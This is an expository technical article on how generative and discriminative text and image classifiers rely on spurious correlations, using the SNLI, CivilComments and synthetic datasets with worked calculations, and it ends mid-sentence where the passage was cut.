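# Generative and discriminative classifiers under spurious correlations, and the accuracy cost of the generative approach

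## Generative classifiers, discriminative classifiers and spurious correlations

A classifier is a model that assigns a label to an input. For example, it might label an online comment "toxic" or "non-toxic", or label a photograph with the name of a species. There are two ways to build one from labelled examples. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of the label y given the input x, and outputs the most probable label. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the input given the label. For online comments, it learns one model of toxic comments and another of non-toxic comments, and it classifies a new comment by comparing how probable the comment is under each.

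Statisticians have compared the two approaches at least since 1975, when Bradley Efron compared logistic regression (discriminative) with discriminant analysis (generative). Discriminative classifiers became much more common with neural networks, partly because nobody had good generative models of images or text. Now that such models exist, interest in generative classifiers has returned. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue that these classifiers are more robust because they have to model the whole input, so they cannot rely on only a few features that happen to correlate with the label in the training data.

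### From Bayes' rule to a decision

Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The first factor, p(x|y), is the class-conditional likelihood, which the generative model supplies. The second, p(y), is the label prior: the probability of each label before the model has seen the input. The denominator p(x) is the probability of the input over all labels together. It is the same number whichever label one is considering, so it cannot change which label wins, and the decision rule drops it:

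ŷ = argmax p(x|y) p(y)

where argmax means "the label y for which the product is largest".

A toy example of comment moderation, with invented numbers, illustrates the rule. Each comment has two features, whether it contains an insulting word and whether it mentions a demographic group. One comment in five is toxic. Among toxic comments, 70% contain an insulting word and 60% mention a group, compared with 10% and 20% of non-toxic comments. The two features are independent within each label, so their probabilities multiply.

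| Comment | Likelihood if toxic | Times prior 0.2 | Likelihood if non-toxic | Times prior 0.8 | Probability of toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting word, group mentioned | 0.42 | 0.084 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 84% |
| Insulting word, no group | 0.28 | 0.056 | 0.08 | 0.064 | 47% |
| Group mentioned, no insulting word | 0.18 | 0.036 | 0.18 | 0.144 | 20% |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.024 | 0.72 | 0.576 | 4% |

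The classifier labels the first comment toxic but not the second, although both contain the insulting word. The difference is due to the mention of a group. Without that feature, the insulting word would give 0.14 for toxic against 0.08 for non-toxic, or a 64% probability of toxic. So a generative classifier still uses an irrelevant feature if it is more frequent under one label, because the feature enters the likelihood like any other.

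A discriminative classifier that had learned p(y|x) exactly would produce the same last column, since Bayes' rule is an identity. If both kinds of classifier learned the data distribution exactly, they would agree on every input, including the ones they get wrong. Any difference in how far a spurious feature misleads them must come from imperfect learning, due to finite data, the models' limited capacity or wrong assumptions, and what each training objective rewards.

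### Scoring a text once per label

Real texts have far more than two features, and the usual way to obtain p(x|y) for them is an autoregressive language model, the type behind GPT. Such a model predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each from the tokens before it. Normally every text starts with the same neutral marker. Li and colleagues replace that marker with a label token, one for each class, and otherwise train the model in the ordinary way, with the correct label in front of each text. The probability of the text given the label is then a product over tokens, and its logarithm a sum:

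log p(x|y) = log p(x₁|y) + log p(x₂|x₁, y) + … + log p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, y)

At test time the true label is unknown, so the model scores the text once with each label token in front. Suppose the three tokens of a short comment receive log-probabilities of −2.0, −1.0 and −3.0 after the "toxic" token, and −2.0, −1.1 and −5.0 after the "non-toxic" one. The sums are −6.0 and −8.1. The difference of 2.1, of which the third token contributes 2.0, makes the comment about eight times as likely under "toxic" (e to the power 2.1). If one comment in five is toxic, the prior odds of toxicity are one to four, and multiplying them by eight gives final odds of about two to one.

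In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) credit a 2017 study by Dani Yogatama and colleagues with first trying the method with neural text classifiers. That study put the label before the text in a recurrent network, the architecture that preceded Transformers. For images, a diffusion model can replace the language model, with a denoising error used in place of the log-likelihood.

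Implementations often leave out the prior. Li and colleagues include p(y) in their rule, but their text classifier picks the label token that gives the lowest loss over the text, and Kasa and colleagues compare only log p(x|y). Both procedures treat all labels as equally common, which makes no difference to predictions on a balanced dataset. Where toxic comments are rare, it pushes borderline cases towards "toxic". In the toy example, the insulting comment without a group mention would flip to "toxic", with likelihoods of 0.28 against 0.08. Some of the apparent difference between generative and discriminative classifiers on unbalanced data may therefore come from a difference in priors.

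### Generative models that classify discriminatively

A classifier is generative if it predicts the input from the label, and discriminative if it predicts the label from the input, p(y|x). The architecture does not determine which kind it is, and Li and colleagues trained the same Transformer in both directions. A chatbot asked whether a comment is toxic is a generative model in the sense that it can produce text, but it classifies discriminatively because it reads the comment first and then predicts the label. Li and colleagues make the same observation about sentiment analysis, code completion and reasoning, where a language model takes the context and samples the answer.

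A third design sits in between. The joint probability of text and label factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

A language model trained with the label before the text learns to predict the label, and then the text given the label. If the label comes last, the same training procedure teaches the model to predict the text, and then the label given the text. Kasa and colleagues call this second kind of model pseudo-generative. It learns to predict the whole input, as a generative classifier does, but at test time it reads the text once and outputs a label.

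The pseudo-generative family also has a masked variant. Masked language models such as BERT learn to predict hidden tokens from the context on both sides. To classify a text, Kasa and colleagues append the words "The label is" and a blank, which the model can fill only with one of the label words. In theory, it makes no difference whether the label comes before or after the text, because the model uses context on both sides.

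The literature does not use these names consistently. Kasa and colleagues, in their 2025 comparison, also call the pseudo-generative models "generative" for brevity. Li and colleagues treat the label-last model as a discriminative classifier with an extra training task. A claim that "generative" classifiers did well or badly can therefore refer to models that predict the label from the input or to models that score the input under each label. Below, "generative classifier" means only the second kind.

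### Spurious correlations in two datasets

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in a dataset but is not part of the task. When a model relies on such a feature, the feature is called a shortcut. Core features determine the label in the intended task, both in the training data and outside it. In the toy example, the insulting word serves as a core feature, though an unreliable one, and the mention of a group is a spurious feature.

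Natural language inference is the best-documented case. The task is to read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or may be either true or false (neutral). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with 570,152 such pairs. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked them to write three new captions, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. This keeps the three labels balanced. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely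 false.

All SNLI premises describe photographs, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a second corpus, MultiNLI (MNLI), collected in much the same way. Its 433,000 pairs take their premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

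Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on hypotheses alone, without the premises needed to judge whether they follow. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI it reached 53.9% (matched) and 52.3% (mismatched). The clues come from the habits of people who have to write many sentences quickly. To write a false sentence, workers negate something, so "no", "nobody" and "nothing" point to contradiction. To write a true one, they make the premise vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". To write a neutral sentence, which might be true, they add a reason or a purpose. This also makes the sentence longer, and half of all SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral. The example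 in the workers' instructions contains several of these patterns and probably encouraged them.

The problem is the mix of examples in the dataset, which lets a model predict the correct label for reasons unrelated to inference, even though the individual labels are right. Any single word reveals the label for only a small share of the examples, because even the most predictive words are infrequent.

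Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, define this kind of flaw generally. They divide the input into two parts, B and the remainder R, which here are the hypothesis and the premise. The dataset has a structural bias if a model can reliably predict the label from B alone although B should not suffice. A classifier that uses only B is a bias-only model. The definition requires knowing which part of the input contains the bias, but not which words cause it. It also allows a generative classifier to model only the probability of the premise given the label and the hypothesis, instead of modelling the whole input. The label prior then becomes p(y|B), the probability of the label given the hypothesis alone.

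The second running example lacks such a neat division. When the comment-hosting platform Civil Comments closed in 2017, it released its archive for research. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) introduced a dataset of 1.8 million of these comments with toxicity ratings, of which 450,000 are also labeled with the identities they mention. At least ten people rated each comment, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), and a comment's toxicity score is the share of raters who found it toxic.

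Most experiments on shortcuts use CivilComments, the variant in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that face different data at test time than in training. Each comment is labelled toxic or non-toxic, and eight annotations record whether it mentions men, women, LGBTQ people, Christians, Muslims, other religions, Black people or White people. The test set has 3,335 non-toxic and 1,537 toxic comments that mention Black people, a toxic share of about 32%. The share is about 27% for comments that mention LGBTQ people and about 9% for those that mention Christians. In the full archive, about 8% of comments are toxic. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy by treating some identity words as evidence of toxicity, but this makes it more likely to mislabel people's inoffensive comments about those groups. Unlike the hypothesis in SNLI, the identity words are scattered through the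 text, and they can be part of a real attack.

### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data drawn in the same way as the training data. It cannot expose a shortcut, because the spurious correlation holds in the test data too and continues to pay. Out-of-distribution accuracy uses test data drawn differently. *WILDS* describes both with one formula. The data are a mixture of domains d, such as hospitals or demographic groups, each with its own distribution P_d and a weight q_d:

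P = Σ q_d P_d

In a *subpopulation shift*, the test data contain the same domains as the training data but in different proportions. In *domain generalisation*, the test data, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, come from domains absent in training.

The mismatched test set of MNLI is out-of-distribution in this second sense, but it is a poor test for shortcuts, because an out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation the shortcut relies on. The genres are new, but the crowd workers wrote their hypotheses by the same procedure, and the hypothesis-only classifier loses less than two points there.

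The standard measure for CivilComments is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest test accuracy among groups defined by label and spurious feature. Eight identities and two labels give sixteen groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. A model that relies on identity words will do badly on non-toxic comments that mention an identity it associates with toxicity, or on toxic comments that mention an identity it associates with harmlessness.

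A low worst-group accuracy can have another cause. *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small generative classifier with 88.6% accuracy on CivilComments and a worst-group accuracy of zero. A model that labels every comment non-toxic would be expected to score this way, and the classifier's F1 score, a second measure of accuracy, is consistent with this. Such a model fails on the worst group because it has learned almost nothing, not because it has learned a shortcut from identity words. Sampling error also matters, since the smallest group, toxic comments about other religions, has 520 members. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error for that group is about two percentage points.

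For natural language inference, researchers use a hard test set made up of the test examples that a bias-only model gets wrong. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set this way with their hypothesis-only classifier. The best inference model they tried scored 86.5% on the whole set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The generalisation gap is accuracy on the ordinary test set minus accuracy on the hard set. On SNLI, Asael and colleagues measured a gap of 9.7 points (90.8% against 81.0%) for a discriminative classifier built on BART, a pretrained language model. The gap was 38.8 points for a bias-only model built on BART, which still got 31.6% of the hard examples right because the hard set consists of a different bias-only model's errors.

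The gap needs to be reported alongside the accuracies, because random guessing has no gap but is right only a third of the time. A hard set can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the bias. Gururangan and colleagues warn that it may have artifacts of its own, since removing the contradictions that contain "no" makes the word evidence for the other two labels.

The evidence on generative classifiers conflicts by these measures. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 61.4% for a generative classifier and 53.3% for a standard discriminative one, but the generative classifier's in-distribution accuracy was lower, at 79.8% against 90.6%. Kasa and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order for worst-group accuracy on the same benchmark, with 36.7% for the generative classifier and 42.2% for the discriminative one in the largest models they trained from scratch. On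 SNLI, Asael and colleagues removed the generalisation gap with a generative classifier, but it got only 73.2% of the hard examples right, against 81.0% for the discriminative classifier. Under what conditions does a spurious correlation mislead a generative classifier less than a discriminative one? Why is the generative classifier so often less accurate, and how much of that accuracy can further training on the labels recover before the classifier relies on the shortcut again?

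## Why a discriminative loss can stop learning at the shortcut

Li and colleagues give the main argument for generative classifiers in roughly this form. A shortcut yields the right label for most training examples. Once a discriminative classifier uses the shortcut, its loss on those examples is close to zero, so they have little further effect on the model. A generative classifier cannot get its loss near zero this way, because it has to predict every word or pixel of the input, and most of these remain uncertain even when the label is known. It therefore keeps learning, picks up the core features, and uses them to classify.

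We can show with simple calculus that the discriminative loss flattens, but we need experiments to find out whether a generative classifier learns the core features and whether it then relies on them.

### The gradient of the logistic loss

Consider a classifier with two labels, 0 and 1, that computes a score z and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z) of label 1. Its loss on an example with label y, and the derivative of that loss, are

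L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

dL/dz = p − y

If the score is a weighted sum of features x_j with weights w_j, the gradient for each weight is

∂L/∂w_j = (p − y) x_j

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to this quantity. For an example whose correct label is 1, the factor p − y is −0.01 when p = 0.99 and close to −1 when the classifier is confidently wrong. A hundred examples classified correctly with 99% confidence therefore change the weights about as much as one confidently misclassified example. The factor is the same for every feature in an example, so if a shortcut alone has brought p to 0.99, the update to the core feature's weight is also a fiftieth of its size at p = 0.5, where training typically starts.

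The loss saturates on examples the classifier already gets right with high confidence, but not on those where the shortcut fails. Suppose there are 1,000 comments, half of them toxic. A core feature always matches the label, and a shortcut matches it in 950 cases. Both features are +1 when they point to "toxic" and −1 otherwise. Each example pulls on the weights with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. At the start, p is 0.5 for every example, so the total pull on the core weight is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. Now suppose the classifier learns the shortcut first, perhaps because one word is easier to detect than an indirect insult. Using only the shortcut, it does best by giving 95% probability to the label the shortcut points to. The 950 ordinary examples then pull with a total strength of 950 × 0.05 = 47.5, and the 50 exceptions with 50 × 0.95 =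 47.5. These pulls cancel on the shortcut weight, so it stops growing. On the core weight they add up to 95, about a fifth of the original pull.

So saturation slows the learning of the core feature, but stops it completely only if the shortcut is right in every training example. There must be another reason why training on 50 exceptions doesn't eventually make the classifier rely more on the core feature than on the shortcut.

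### Why the exceptions do not correct the classifier

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies linear classifiers on tasks where the core features predict the label perfectly. Its explanation uses the margin, the score multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the correct label. The margin is positive for a correct prediction and large for a confident correct one. When some linear classifier can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

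With only one core feature and one shortcut, as in the example above, the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. With images it does not, because the weights needed to separate the examples by core features alone grow with the number of examples. It takes smaller weights to use the shortcut for the majority and fit only the exceptions by core features. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. For a shortcut with values +1 and −1, the informal version of their theorem bounds its weight w by

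1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut at test time then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a correct prediction with a margin of 1 into a wrong one. As the shortcut becomes less predictive, the exceptions become as hard to fit as the whole dataset, r approaches 1, and the shortcut's weight goes to zero.

A classifier can also fit the exceptions to a shortcut by memorising them. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 generated examples with 300 features: a core feature that was always right, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as the core feature's, so a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gave the same margin as a weight of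 1 on the core feature. The classifier got every training example right, but its accuracy fell below 40% on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It labelled about 90% of the test examples correctly where the shortcut held and about 30% where it did not. It had fitted the exceptions through the noise features, which distinguish individual training examples but are useless on new ones. The classifier had fewer weights than training examples, so this failure does not require an oversized model.

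Slow training is a separate cause of reliance on the shortcut. In the first steps, when all examples have about the same loss, gradient descent adds weight to the shortcut in proportion to how strongly it correlates with the label. Later gradients would remove this weight, but by then they are small. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, even where the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, the shortcut's contribution relative to the core features falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving that contribution requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. They also tested this on neural networks by duplicating the majority examples until these outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks relied more on the shortcut, even though duplication leaves the max-margin solution unchanged.

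### Discriminative losses that avoid saturation

For neural networks, the usual name for the problem is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define it by what happens at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the trained network's response to feature 2:

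dz₂*/ds₁² < 0

Here s₁ is the strength of feature 1 and z₂* is the response to feature 2. They prove that this happens under cross-entropy loss (the general form of the logistic loss) when two features of unequal strength are coupled, or occur in the same examples. The proof covers a linear approximation of a very wide network. They illustrate the effect with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network that learns to follow the arrows reaches zero loss without learning chess, even though the book contains the information needed to learn it.

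Their remedy keeps the classifier discriminative but replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores. This keeps the network from becoming almost certain, so p − y does not vanish. They tested a variant on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and blond men made up 0.85% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The variant had four settings to tune, so the gain may be harder to get when nobody knows which group is at risk.

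Puli and colleagues designed losses that increase again once the margin passes a threshold, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. For their linear task, they proved that a classifier with equal margins on all training examples uses only the core feature if there are more examples than features.

These results narrow the argument for generative classifiers, because saturation is a property of the standard cross-entropy loss on labels, and changing that loss doesn't require modeling the input.

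### What changes when the model predicts the input

A generative text classifier also trains with cross-entropy, but it applies the loss to every token. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.2, the gradient on that token's score is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, whether or not an earlier token revealed the label. Most tokens in a comment stay hard to predict, so the loss does not flatten.

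However, most of this gradient has little to do with the label. A model can raise the probability of a comment by learning grammar, common phrases and the topics people argue about, much of which is the same for toxic and non-toxic comments. To learn the core features, it must also learn how the words depend on the label, and this dependence may account for only a small part of the loss.

Lewis and Fan (2019) made the saturation argument for generative training in *Generative Question Answering*, several years before Li and colleagues. One of their examples is the question "What colour is the grass?", asked about a picture. A discriminative model can learn to answer "green" without using the picture, but a generative model has to predict the words of the question, and it cannot give "grass" a high probability without connecting the word to the picture.

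Their text model answers questions about a passage by choosing a span of words from it. For a passage c, question q and answer a, it learns

p(q, a|c) = p(a|c) p(q|a, c)

The model scores each candidate answer by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the label prior, here the probability of the answer before the model reads the question. The second is the probability of the question given the passage and the answer, which a language model computes word by word. At test time the model scores the 250 candidates with the highest prior and returns the one with the highest product. The full system also includes discriminative fine-tuning. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, its answer exactly matched the reference in 77.1% of test cases, compared with 79.5% for the best discriminative model in the comparison.

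To test for shortcuts, Lewis and Fan built three small training sets from SQuAD, one each for answers that were numbers, dates and people. They kept only questions whose passage contained a single item of the right type. On the dates set, for example, a model could always find the answer by picking the only date in the passage. The test passages contained several dates, so the model had to use the question. Each training and test set had roughly 1,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

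| Model | Numbers | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item of the right type | 29.4 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
| Lewis and Fan's answer prior, without the question | 37.2 | 35.6 | 32.6 |
| BiDAF (discriminative) | 33.0 | 35.4 | 30.1 |
| QANet (discriminative) | 32.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| Lewis and Fan's full model | 58.5 | 64.7 | 53.1 |

The discriminative models did about as well as the baselines that ignore the question, and on numbers and people they did slightly worse than the answer prior. The generative model beat the better discriminative model by 23 to 25 points. This is the most favourable case for the saturation argument, because the training data contains no exceptions to the shortcut to learn from.

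Pretraining confounds the comparison, though. Lewis and Fan's model used word representations from language models they had already trained on Wikipedia text, which could help a lot with only 1,000 training questions. They did not test a discriminative model with the same representations on these subsets. On the full SQuAD test set, plain BiDAF scored 77.3 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, while a version with similar representations and an additional attention layer scored 85.8.

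The gains were much smaller on adversarial SQuAD, which adds to each passage a distracting sentence that almost answers the question. Here the models had trained on ordinary SQuAD. The generative model scored 47.3 F1 on one version and 57.8 on the other, compared with 46.6 and 56.0 for the best earlier model. It scored 83.9 on the ordinary test set, so the distractors lowered its score sharply too.

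Lewis and Fan wrote that saturation leaves "no incentive for further learning on the example", but later work has qualified this claim. It is nearly true of their biased subsets. In most datasets, however, the shortcut has exceptions, and the failure to learn beyond it also depends on how the classifier fits those exceptions. Asael and colleagues' results on SNLI also show that relying less on a bias does not guarantee better answers.

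### Gradient norms and training objectives on CivilComments

Li and colleagues tested the argument more directly by measuring the size of the gradient for individual comments during training and averaging it separately over majority and minority examples. The minority examples were toxic comments that mention Black people. In the discriminative classifier, the majority gradient soon fell to almost zero, while the minority gradient started high and decayed later. In the generative classifier, the two groups had gradients of similar size throughout, and both grew slightly.

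The discriminative half of this result fits the saturation account well. The generative half is weaker evidence, because the gradient on an individual text would stay large whatever the model had learned. Li and colleagues note that there is always some way to make a single example more likely. Even a model that had learned the exact distribution of comments would have large gradients on individual comments, though these would average to zero. We also cannot tell from the size of a gradient whether the model is learning about insults, identity words or punctuation.

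The minority group consists of toxic comments that mention Black people. Comments that mention Black people are toxic more often than comments in general, so a shortcut from the identity word to "toxic" would help on this group. The group may be hard for the discriminative classifier simply because toxic comments are rare.

In the second test, Li and colleagues compared three training objectives for an autoregressive Transformer of fixed size and design. They trained it to predict only the label from the text, to predict the text and then the label, or to predict the text from the label.

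| Training objective | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Adding p(x) did not change worst-group accuracy, which it would be expected to improve if generative training helped by teaching the model better features in general. Only the model that scored the text under each label did better on the worst group, and it lost almost 12 points of average accuracy.

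This is good evidence that the direction of prediction matters for this architecture, but it probably overstates the benefit. The discriminative encoder in Li and colleagues' main comparison had a worst-group accuracy of 53.3%. A version that sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally reached 58.1%, close to the generative classifier's 61.4%. Balancing matters because the generative classifier leaves out the label prior, which makes it predict "toxic" more often. This helps on groups of toxic comments but lowers average accuracy, which was 79.8%, below the roughly 89% that a model would get by calling every comment non-toxic. Li and colleagues did not separate the effect of leaving out the prior from the effect of learning more features.

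The finding that p(x) adds nothing has not held up everywhere either. Kasa and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models from scratch to predict the text and then the label. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 52.9% for the medium model and 54.0% for the large one, compared with 43.3% and 42.2% for BERT models of similar size. At the smallest size, GPT-2 scored 3.8% and BERT scored 38.1%. The models differ in architecture as well as objective, and each result comes from a single random seed, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of p(x) as Li and colleagues' test does.

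Evidence from images agrees with Li and colleagues on this point. In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) studied models that learn to reconstruct an image and predict its label from the same internal representation, and concluded that this kind of generative modelling is not enough to prevent shortcut learning. These models learn p(x) and p(y|x), so the result does not apply to classifiers that learn p(x|y).

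### Learning a feature without relying on it

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from learning the core features to using them. A classifier can represent a feature well and still give it little weight in the decision.

A discriminative classifier can learn to recognise the object and still rely on the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained a network to tell landbirds from waterbirds on a version in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images with mixed backgrounds, but about 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data, but it gave more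 weight to the background. Retraining only the last layer, on a small dataset without the correlation, largely corrected the weighting.

The same may be true of methods designed to improve performance on the worst group. Group DRO, one of the most successful, gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. According to *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), its advantage comes largely from weighting features better in the last layer, and standard training learns features of similar quality.

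This also casts doubt on the earlier claim that a discriminative classifier stops learning at the shortcut. The Waterbirds network may have learned to recognise birds during earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But Kirichenko and colleagues obtained similar results without such pretraining, using images made of two stacked pictures. The simpler picture was the shortcut and the harder one was the core feature. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, they could recover the core feature almost perfectly from the network's internal representation. When it always matched, they could still do so for handwritten digits and clothing, but not for photographs of cars and trucks.

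*Freeze then Train* (2022) shows theoretically that standard training learns the core features when they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. Yang and colleagues added a small blue patch to 90% of the photographs of blond people in CelebA and trained a discriminative classifier on hair colour. When they tried to reconstruct the photographs from its hidden layer, the patch came out sharply but the faces came out poorly. In a related test, classifiers with smaller hidden layers focused more on the patch. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that a network remains susceptible to spurious correlations after last-layer retraining, even where its worst-group accuracy improves.

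Li and colleagues acknowledge that a generative classifier that learns both core and spurious features may not use them equally. They expect it to give more weight to whichever features agree with the label more consistently, which favours the core features only if those are the more consistent ones. In the invented comment-moderation example, a mention of a demographic group triples the odds that a comment is toxic. More training would not reduce that factor, because it is the correct value for the training data.

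## How much weight a generative classifier gives to a shortcut

By Bayes' rule, a generative classifier that has learned the training distribution q exactly, and uses the training label frequencies as its prior, relies on a shortcut just as much as an equally exact discriminative one. When the core feature c and the shortcut z are independent within each label, we can read off how much the shortcut counts. For labels +1 and −1, the log-odds are a sum:

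log [q(+1|x) / q(−1|x)] = log [q(+1) / q(−1)] + log [q(c|+1) / q(c|−1)] + log [q(z|+1) / q(z|−1)]

If the shortcut points to the correct label in 90% of the examples of each class, the last term has magnitude ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and favors the label the shortcut points to. No other value predicts the training labels better. On test data where the shortcut is right only half the time, the best value would be zero, but nothing in the training data shows this.

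So a generative classifier can be more robust than an exact model only if its error in q(y|x) reduces its reliance on the shortcut. Such an error can come from imperfect learning, which can also increase that reliance, or from a deliberate change to the prior. Gaining robustness this way usually lowers in-distribution accuracy somewhat, unless the core feature is so reliable that the shortcut adds no useful information.

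### A dataset with known weights

Li and colleagues studied these effects on artificial data simple enough for the weights to be worked out by hand. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example has three kinds of features:

- a core feature, normally distributed with mean y and standard deviation s
- a shortcut, equal to yB with probability 0.9 and to −yB otherwise
- about a thousand noise features, normally distributed around zero and unrelated to the label

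The shortcut agrees with the label in majority examples but not in minority examples. In the main experiment s is 0.15, so the core feature would have to fall 6.7 standard deviations from its mean to have the wrong sign. A classifier that used only the core feature would therefore make almost no mistakes.

Their generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It fits a multivariate normal distribution to each class, with separate means μ₊ and μ₋ but a shared covariance matrix Σ, and picks the class under which the example is more probable. With balanced classes, this amounts to taking the sign of a weighted sum of the features, with weights

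w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Their discriminative classifier is logistic regression without a penalty on the weights, which approaches the max-margin classifier on data like these.

### The weights with unlimited data

If B = 1 and there is enough data to estimate every mean and variance exactly, LDA gives the noise features zero weight. Because the core feature and the shortcut are independent within each class, LDA gives each a weight equal to the difference between its class means divided by its within-class variance.

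The core feature has means +1 and −1 and variance s². Its weight is therefore 2/s², which is 88.9 at s = 0.15 and 5.56 at s = 0.6.

The shortcut's mean in class +1 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the class means differ by 1.6. The shortcut's square is always 1, so its variance within each class is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Dividing the difference in means by the variance gives a weight of 1.6/0.36 ≈ 4.44.

Now consider a minority example from class +1, where the shortcut is −1. LDA gets it wrong if

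w_core × c − 4.44 < 0

that is, if the core feature is below 4.44/w_core. At s = 0.15 this threshold is 0.05, more than six standard deviations below the mean of 1, so LDA almost never makes the mistake. At s = 0.6 the threshold is 0.8, only a third of a standard deviation below the mean, and LDA gets about 37% of minority examples wrong.

The exact posterior has the same core weight, but its shortcut weight is 2.20 instead of 4.44. At s = 0.6, its threshold is 2.20/5.56 = 0.40, about one standard deviation below the mean, and its error on minority examples is about 16%. The table adds a case with an even noisier core feature. A classifier that used only the core feature would have the same error rate in both groups.

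| s | Core feature alone | LDA, minority | Exact posterior, minority | LDA, all examples | Exact posterior, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 | 4.8% | 36.9% | 15.7% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 88.9% | 53.9% | 8.9% | 7.0% |

At s = 0.6, using the shortcut cuts the exact posterior's overall error from 4.8% to 2.5%, so it is worth using if only average accuracy matters. LDA relies on the shortcut more than the exact posterior does, and its average error is also higher.

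LDA overweights the shortcut because it models a feature with only two values as normally distributed. In class +1, it fits a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A value of −1 is then three standard deviations from the mean of class +1 but only a third of a standard deviation from the mean of class −1. Under the fitted distributions, class −1 is about 85 times as likely as class +1, while the true ratio is 9.

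Logistic regression does not have this problem, because the exact log-odds in this dataset are a weighted sum of the features, which is the form it fits. With unlimited data it converges to the exact posterior, so at s = 0.6 the shortcut would mislead it less than the generative classifier. This difference depends on how the shortcut is distributed. Mai and Liao (2019), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, consider two normally distributed classes with the same covariance, and in that setting LDA and logistic regression reach the same weights with unlimited data.

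At s = 0.15, both classifiers would get practically every minority example right if they had enough data, so any advantage for LDA must come from how the two behave when data are scarce.

### The same dataset with few examples

A max-margin classifier minimises the size of its weights, and with 1,024 noise features it can fit its training examples with small weights by memorising their noise. With 32 training examples and a noise variance of 0.36, as in Li and colleagues' main experiment, each example's noise vector has a squared length of about 1,024 × 0.36 = 369, and the vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. A weight vector along one of them can therefore give that example a margin of 1 with a squared length of only 1/369, while hardly affecting the others. Fitting all 32 examples this way takes weights with a total squared length of 32/369, or about 0.09, whereas fitting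 them by the core feature alone takes more than 1.
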